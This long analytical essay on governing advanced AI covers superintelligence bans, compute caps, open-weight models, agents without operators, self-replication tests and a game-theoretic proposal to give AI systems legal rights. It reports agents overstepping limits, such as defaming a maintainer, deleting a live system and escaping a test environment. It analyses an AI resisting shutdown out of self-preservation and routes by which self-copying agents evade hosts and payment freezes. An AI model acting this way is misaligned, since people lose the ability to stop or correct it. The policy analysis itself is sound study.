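Aguirre gives three reasons to think that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. First, control is a contest in which a system with aims of its own has a reason to resist people who might change them. A superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than those people. Second, even a system that wants what its makers want would be too fast for them to supervise well. Aguirre compares its supervisors to a chief executive whose staff works 50 times faster than the executive does. Almost a year of the staff's work would go by in the executive's week, so the executive would have to approve decisions without understanding them or hold up everything the company did. Third, competition pushes companies to hand over more decisions to AI and skimp on safeguards.

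The second reason is the most persuasive because it does not assume that the system is hostile, but it is mainly a reason to doubt comprehensibility and case-by-case override. An executive who understands nothing can still close the company unless the staff prevent it. The third reason is about institutions, so a treaty that ended the competition would partly remove it. Many rules also need less control than Aguirre's standard requires. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents crossed their behavioural boundaries, but staff could still shut them down.

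Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They ask whether anyone could write a checker, a program that examines any other program and always says correctly whether running it would harm people. They prove that nobody can:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program that is harmless in itself, and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as it finishes.
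3. The combined program does harm only if the original one eventually finishes, so the checker's answer reveals whether it does.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish.
5. Therefore the checker cannot exist.

The proof concerns all possible programs and does not show that any particular program is impossible to verify. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They could do this because they had written its roughly 8,700 lines of code with a proof in mind. A checker can also reject every program it fails to verify, which would exclude many safe programs but never approve a harmful one.

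Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which would make its behaviour as hard to predict as that of programs in general. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, but its owner can contain it by disconnecting it from the network or cutting the power. The real difficulty is practical, because nobody has written a complete definition of harm that a checker could use or proved anything like the seL4 result for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

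Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* calls superintelligence "inherently uncontrollable", but these arguments don't establish that. The case for a ban can rest on the weaker claims that nobody knows how to control such a system, that nobody can show in advance that a given attempt will work, and that a failure could be permanent.

### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let developers build systems that lack at least one of these, such as a highly capable program that does only one kind of work. The chapter "How to not build AGI" sets out how states could prevent developers from building systems that combine all three.

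Developers would first report the compute used for any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. States would then forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model or to run an AI system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Hardware running at that speed would reach the training cap in 116 days. Aguirre set the training cap above the compute used to train any model by early 2025, and regulators could adjust both caps.

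The speed cap is unusual because most compute rules apply only to training. It would keep a system from thinking far faster than the people supervising it (the slow executive problem). But the cap is loose. If each of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had written 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and each token had taken 2 × 10¹² operations, together they would have used about 0.24% of the cap. Aguirre relies on other measures for systems below the caps, including strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, court orders to halt dangerous work, and licences that require a safety case.

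Chips would enforce the caps. In one version, a chip performs only a set amount of computation before it needs a new permission signal, so whoever issues the signals can turn a model off by withholding them. *Keep the Future Human* claims that current chips already contain what a first version needs, though Sastry and colleagues were less optimistic about such mechanisms.

### MIRI's draft agreement

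In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft treaty is for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its limits on training are much lower than Aguirre's. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would have to declare training runs above 10²² FLOP and let the coalition monitor them. People could keep using today's models.

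The draft relies heavily on verification because the two leading countries do not trust each other. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was computing. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden ones. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

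Those five years would shrink to about two months if training methods became 27 times more efficient. The draft therefore also forbids research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban makes the agreement more durable but much more intrusive, because a few people working on a better algorithm at a whiteboard are harder to detect than chips. Many such algorithms would also make harmless AI cheaper.

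Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disabling the facility. Unlike the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, such action would follow rules members had agreed on beforehand. It could still start a war if the violator had nuclear weapons. MIRI's team believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but concedes the political will does not exist.

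### Bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would stop the training and modification of systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the government could dissolve a company that broke the law, and that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements.

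| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most training compute allowed | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Below 10²⁵ operations during the pause |
| Limit on running systems | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Large clusters only in monitored facilities | No release of unreleased systems during the pause |
| Who would adopt it | The United States, China and others | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States |

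Perrigo (2026) reported on a similar bill in Britain in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban, but the government said it was not the right approach.

### Governing without control

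Aguirre and MIRI's team agree with the control thesis that people could not keep a superintelligence within limits, but they don't share its conclusion about institutions. They still propose laws, inspectors and penalties. Their position is consistent because the laws would only require people not to build a superintelligence.

States use inspection, licensing and punishment both to prevent chemical weapons and to regulate medicines, so preventing a technology can reasonably be counted as a way of governing it. A defender of the control thesis might object that governance excludes prohibition, but that would make the thesis much weaker than it sounds. It would mean only that nobody can safely *use* a system they cannot control.

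A ban needs technical control over chips and data centres, as well as governments that can make their own companies obey. It applies only to the systems it forbids, so every AI agent it permits still needs some other form of governance.

### Objections to a ban

States may refuse to give up the benefits of superintelligence. The United States and China have rejected calls to slow AI development for safety, according to *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, an Albanian news report. The Standard reports that a US executive order rules out compulsory licences for new models. Aguirre argues that AI tools could provide most of the benefits, and that a superintelligence would take power from the state that built it. He says the United States and China would each have to reach that conclusion for themselves before negotiating. As a precedent, he says that armies have not tried to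 breed genetically engineered soldiers, though he admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record.

His reply works better for his own caps than for MIRI's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, or 20 times what MIRI would allow. Better methods now get more capability from the same amount of compute, but companies would still have to abandon most of their plans. A government that considers superintelligence unlikely would be giving up a great deal to avoid it.

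Some states might also sign the treaty and then cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Large AI projects are easier to detect than biological weapons laboratories because of the chips and power they need. Detection would become harder if dangerous AI could be built with fewer chips and less power.

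A second difficulty is that nobody knows where a treaty should set the limit. Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and he calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. The American bill defines superintelligence by what it can do, such as outperforming people in most fields. That definition is closer to the danger, but a developer may not learn that a model meets it until after training.

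The bill tries to solve this by also banning systems with warning signs. According to HK01, these are evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a prosecutor could argue that the bill covers a model already on sale. A narrower reading would cover fewer products, but it would require tests to show which models are dangerous, and models can recognise tests. A compute cap doesn't depend on such tests, though it would forbid some harmless models. For a danger that might be irreversible, the cap is the better main rule because officials can apply it before training begins.

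Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have suggested a more gradual limit. They wrote on 30 November that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. This would let development continue, but regulators would again have to judge whether the safeguards worked.

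It is also unclear how long a ban would have to last. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. If Aguirre is right that superintelligence is inherently uncontrollable, the ban would never end. *Keep the Future Human*, however, allows that people might later choose to build some form of controllable AGI.

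A long ban could delay the research that might make it unnecessary. Amodei believes the models of 2023 were too weak for scientists to learn much about the dangers from them. If so, scientists may also need stronger models than today's to learn how to control a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban can answer that there is still plenty to study in today's models, as the agents of 2026 demonstrated. But a ban that depends on compute gets harder to enforce every year, as Aguirre acknowledges. Such a ban is more realistic as a way to gain years for research than as a permanent solution, and those years would help only if governments paid for the research.

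### The September declaration and what followed

A group of governments has asked for measures much milder than a ban. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a declaration, reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that calls for AI to remain under human control. It asks companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

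The declaration had 22 signatories at its launch but covered 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and another signatory was the president of the European Commission. News reports often describe it as a declaration by 22 countries, but President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) also gives the number as 20. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow down or pause. enikos.gr's *AI* reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

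The declaration depends on technical control in a way that a ban does not, because it calls for companies to keep AI under human control but does not specify what they should do if they can't. An institution that convenes states after a model crosses a threshold would also intervene later than a cap on training would.

Critics have raised two objections to the proposal. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls made at the UN that week but said that the urgency required practical solutions. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, thinks that politicians have lost control of the companies rather than the technology. He told the news agency AWP that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and that Europe and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and threatening executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge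 Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcement would be quicker, as Spielkamp says, but it would do nothing about a project in a country that chose not to enforce such laws.

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). On 9 November six governments, including France and Canada, signed a further declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive findings. The French presidency said developers would also provide ways of interrupting their models, but its announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*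 (2026). None of these commitments would stop a company from trying to build superintelligence. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? A treaty binds the states that join, which must then restrain their own chipmakers, data centres and developers. MIRI's version also restricts individual researchers. States that stay outside respond only to pressure.

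2. What must those people be able to do? They must refrain from building certain systems, which takes no control over AI. Governments must be able to enforce this at home and prove to one another that they have done so.

3. What must the state be able to see? It must know where the chips are and what they are computing. Under MIRI's draft it must also know what researchers are working on, which is harder to observe.

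4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? It acts before anyone trains the system, which is early enough if the line is in the right place. If a model below the cap turns out to be dangerous, the ban has come too late for that model.

5. What happens if the system works against its operator? A ban works only if nobody builds such a system. If someone broke the ban and then lost control, other states could withhold the permission signals from its chips, but a superintelligence might find a way around them.

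## Open-weight models and agents that no one operates

Every measure described so far acts on a person, a company or a government that is able to obey. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall its parameters, or "weights", once other people have downloaded them. An AI agent could also keep running after its operator has gone into hiding, lost track of it or abandoned it. Suing or threatening people does nothing about a running copy that nobody can stop.

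### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and customers use the model through servers the developer controls. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap in hacking skills was wider. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind.

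The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got similar results for GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

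The true gap could be larger or smaller. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

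An open-weight model can be dangerous even while it lags behind closed models. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its hacking skills matched those of closed models from about January or February, before the unusually large jump that AISI saw in two closed models in April. Yet Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a security fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive it. The model used the published fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

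### What a developer can do after release

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No order to Z.ai could switch off its open-weight model GLM-5.3 worldwide, and a recall by the European Commission would not reach every copy either.

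According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses several abilities, including the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. The developer can still publish a safer version, warn the makers of vulnerable software, or sue people who break the licence, but none of these steps stops a copy running on a private machine.

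Developers can do more before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data used to train several small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But a user could still supply dangerous information in a prompt. Filtering is also probably harder for hacking, because finding flaws to fix takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit.

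### Agents with unknown or absent operators

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw that the code was AI-generated and rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The agent had searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent was still active when Shambaugh wrote in a later post that nobody had claimed responsibility.

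The operator came forward mid-month but remained anonymous. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he calls the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to software projects on its own. He apologised and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. Nobody has independently confirmed this. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

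The agent had an operator all along, regardless of who wrote the post. Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to or sue, but neither do most victims of anonymous abuse online, and a court can order a website to disclose the information it holds about an account. The operator had made identification harder by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and by switching between several AI models.

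In other cases, the operator was known but not paying enough attention. OpenAI, for example, missed one version of its research model in its July shutdown. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, describe an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They warn that people check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

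Two companies have also deliberately locked themselves out of an agent's account. In October 2024, Nous Research and Flashbots gave an agent sole control of a social media account for a set period by keeping the password inside a protected area of a processor. They could not post as the agent, but whoever ran the machine could still turn it off. None of these cases involved an agent that lasted on the internet with no one able to stop it.

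### Tests of self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new machines might outlast its operator. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divided this ability into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing them on new machines, and staying there. They tested five models on 20 groups of tasks in controlled environments, simulating some outside services. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine when the researchers used the hardest versions. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to reach that standard.

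The models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

By AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in the real world, because a model would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If an attempt took five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, it would succeed about 8% of the time. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model in these tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

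More recent tests have covered breaking into machines, which an agent would have to do if it could not rent them. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed AISI's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, starting with access to the network. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the model also broke out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

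An open-weight model can download its own weights instead of having to steal them, an advantage that the overall scores don't capture. It still needs somewhere to run and a way to pay for it.

### An agent on rented servers

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it as an agent on a rented server abroad. They tell it to make money, pay the hosting company $10,000 in advance and stop checking on it. The agent begins breaking into small businesses' systems and demanding ransoms. If the server costs $20 an hour, the advance lasts about three weeks, after which the agent has to pay for its own hosting. The law can still reach four parties.

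| Who | What they can do | Lever | How the lever can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hold back its next model | Rules on release; liability | This copy keeps running |
| Hosting company | Switch off the server and hand over records | Court orders; hosting duties | The agent moves to another host |
| Payment provider | Freeze the money and identify the payer | Money-laundering rules; sanctions | The agent pays in cryptocurrency |
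| User | Stop the agent and compensate victims | Liability; criminal law | The user has vanished or used a false name |

The hosting company has the most useful power because it can turn off the server without understanding the model or influencing its behaviour. It only needs to know which server to turn off. The developer-governance view therefore still holds in this case, since it has always included the companies that supply what AI needs to run. But it now depends on a company that did not choose the model and may not know what its customer is doing.

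If the agent can copy itself, stopping it depends on how quickly hosts find the copies and switch them off. Suppose each copy can set up another with a different host every 12 hours. If hosts take 24 hours to find a copy and switch it off, it makes two more in that time, and the number grows for as long as the agent can pay. If they take 8 hours, they switch off each copy before it can make another. Ten copies would use up the $10,000 in about two days, so freezing the agent's income would also limit its spread.

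These levers would fail in several cases. The user could run the agent at home, where no hosting company is involved. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The agent could also rent servers from a host in a country that ignores foreign requests, or take over other people's machines. The Conficker worm, for example, infected millions of Windows computers starting in 2008. Technology companies blocked the web addresses it used to receive instructions, but it stayed on many machines for years because their owners did not remove it.

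Payments can be equally hard to stop. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, relies partly on programs that nobody can alter or remove. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that these programs were nobody's property, so the Treasury could not use its sanctions law against them. Prosecutors instead charged the people behind the service. A jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, on one charge in 2025, but the programs stayed online.

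If an agent needed no money and could spread across hijacked machines faster than their owners could clean them, the control thesis would be true of that agent. The state could still help potential victims protect themselves, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and try to prevent the release of the next such model.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers. An issuer would check who was responsible for an agent and give the agent a digitally signed credential, which a website could verify before dealing with the agent. If the agent caused trouble, the website would know whom to contact, and the issuer could cancel the credential. Under this system, Shambaugh could have complained to the operator immediately. GitHub, the site where the agent offered its code, already allows automated accounts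 only if a person takes responsibility for them, but its users cannot see who that person is.

Identifiers would work well for businesses that want customers to trust their agents, but an agent trying to avoid detection would pose as a human. To prevent this, websites would have to make people prove they are human, which would take some privacy from honest users and give agents a reason to borrow or steal human identities. A bank could reasonably ask for such proof, but a discussion forum probably shouldn't.

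### Duties on hosting companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. RepliBench offers some evidence that identity checks would obstruct an agent acting alone, though the agent could hire a person to pass them. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users, which would destroy open access. Checking only the people who rent powerful servers would avoid most of this problem, because anyone could still download the model.

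A more drastic idea is to make companies responsible for which models they host. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would be a poor way to deal with agents that have no operator, because an agent running on an American open-weight model is just as hard to trace. It would also push users of Chinese models towards foreign hosts or their own machines, where American officials see less.

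It would be better to require hosts to know who pays for large servers, keep records, and have staff who can switch off a server within hours of a credible report. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise argues that the debate about chips underrates cloud services and identity systems. This duty needs exceptions and a way to appeal, or people could use false reports to shut down a competitor's servers. Many countries would also need to adopt it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer open-weight models to its customers, so there is no short list of hosts to regulate.

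### Detection from public sources

Hosts can switch off an agent only if someone notices it. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system may have escaped human control. The easiest to collect include conversations that users have published and signs that a system is doing far more than its task requires. The researchers consider unexpected copying between machines equally valuable, but hard to detect without a regulator's access to private data. Activity at inhuman speed or at all hours is a weak sign because it is easy to mimic.

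Bollinger and colleagues' most promising idea is to watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that uses one of those models has to contact the company at every step. This would work best for closed models. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server never contacts those companies, and the researchers acknowledge that outsiders see least when an agent runs locally. They also say public sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed case of loss of control on which to test their methods.

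Public detection may miss an agent simply because the agent looks like one of the many ordinary programs that rent servers and send messages. Detection is therefore most useful for showing hosts and police where to look, and as a check on companies that would rather not disclose an incident.

### Rules on releasing weights

Of these remedies, only a rule on release acts before the weights are public. China, which produces most of the leading open-weight models, has begun to consider one. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect the rule to allow the free release of basic models, require a security review for advanced ones and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. Ding and Anderson report that in October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military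 targets. Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model.

The United States has no comparable rule. The White House's voluntary review of advanced models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A compulsory rule might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

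Companies that use open-weight models oppose a ban. More than 70 of them, including Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. The company's staff turned to open-weight models to investigate the attack because the safeguards on closed models misclassified their work as hacking. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. But these models also help hackers. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report.

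Governments can regulate open-weight models without banning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but calls for developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting AI companies from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly release weights that had passed an independent risk evaluation.

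Such an evaluation is easier because open-weight models trail closed ones by several months. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level, regulators have had time to see how people misuse closed models of similar ability, and software makers have had time to repair flaws. A regulator could delay the release of a model whose closed equivalent had proved dangerous until defences had improved. This would work less well if the gap shrank or if the open-weight model had an unusual skill that closed models lacked. It wouldn't help if someone stole the weights or if a developer in another country published a similar model.

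### The five questions

1. Whose conduct does the lever act on? Before release, it acts on the developer. Afterwards it acts mainly on hosts and payment companies, which are easier to find than an anonymous user but had no part in making the model.

2. What must that person be able to do? A developer must be able to keep its weights secret, and a host must be able to switch off a server. Neither has to control what the model does.

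3. What must the state be able to see? It must be able to connect harmful activity to a particular machine and find out who runs or pays for it. That becomes much harder when the machine belongs to the user or to someone who doesn't know it has been hijacked.

4. Does the lever act before harm becomes irreversible? A rule on release can. Hosting duties begin to help only once someone has noticed the agent, and no later measure brings back published weights.

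5. What happens if the system works against its operator? A host can still cut it off, even if the operator has disappeared. If the system can move to new machines faster than people can find and disconnect the old ones, shutting down individual servers no longer stops it.

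## Proposals to make AI systems themselves subject to law

If an AI agent has no operator, there is nobody a court can order to stop it. Some legal scholars would therefore apply the law to the AI system itself. Courts cannot do that today because AI systems are not legal persons and own nothing a court could take away. One proposal would give capable AI systems legal rights, so that they gain more by cooperating with people than by fighting them. Another would give AI agents legal duties and have developers build them to follow those duties.

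### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a capable AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. Under current law the system is property, so the owner may shut it down or retrain it. The owner has a good reason to do so, because the system uses expensive computing power to pursue the wrong goal. Either action would prevent the system from reaching its goal, so it has a reason to resist and to disable anyone who would help the owner, such as the police.

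Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Each player can "attack", which means trying to disable the other permanently, or "ignore", which means leaving the other alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the system down. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
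|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

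Threats may deter a government, which has a country to protect, but they would not deter this AI, because it already expects people to shut it down and a court could do nothing worse.

A legal right not to be shut down might help. Suppose humans make the AI work for them but leave it with 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep 3,000. Humans would also give something up for as long as the right lasted, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

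### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. They have in mind ordinary bargains that a court could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

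In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, and the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than it would gain from a one-sided attack. If both expect to trade for that long, neither has a reason to attack.

Mutual attack is still possible, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. How much trust each side needs depends on what trade is worth. If trade is worth C in total and p is the chance that the other side will not attack, trading is the better choice when

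p > 1,000 / (C − 4,000).

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will not attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 4,667 | 14,000 | 10% |

Two sides that expect only just enough trade would need to trust each other almost completely. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself build trust by showing the AI that humans intended to trade.

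They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that including it would just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose each exchange carries some risk of being the last. Trade is then worth 3 divided by that risk, which exceeds 5,000 only if the risk is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, a 0.06% risk means about a 20% chance each year that trade will end. A side that thought the risk was higher would do better to attack, however long trade might last. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger gains from each exchange would keep trade the better choice at higher risks.

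### What the rights proposal assumes

The model applies to AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think people can simply control weaker systems and rights would not restrain a system strong enough to win easily.

They illustrate the cost of conflict with a war that destroys 20% of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, it could expect 94% from fighting. Leaving aside the gains from trade, people could then keep at most about 6% in any deal that the AI preferred to war.

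Trade must also remain worthwhile for the AI once it can do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to repair its servers and save its computing power for its own goals. If it was short of electricity instead, it would have to compete with people for something they need to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply.

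The AI must also have goals that owning property would help it achieve, and something it would mind losing. Fining one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have achieved little, because they wanted a test score and some risked that score to help the group. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems that can copy themselves, but suggest that copies with the same goals might act as one player. A penalty would then have to apply to the property the copies owned together.

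To support the general idea, they cite evidence that trade reduces violence. In India, for example, cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But these were groups of people with similar abilities who needed one another, and even among people trade does not always keep the peace. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

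Rights could also help an AI become strong enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. They admit that the delay could turn a war people might win into one people would lose. Their reply is weaker if people still have a good chance of shutting the system down, because people would lose that chance by waiting.

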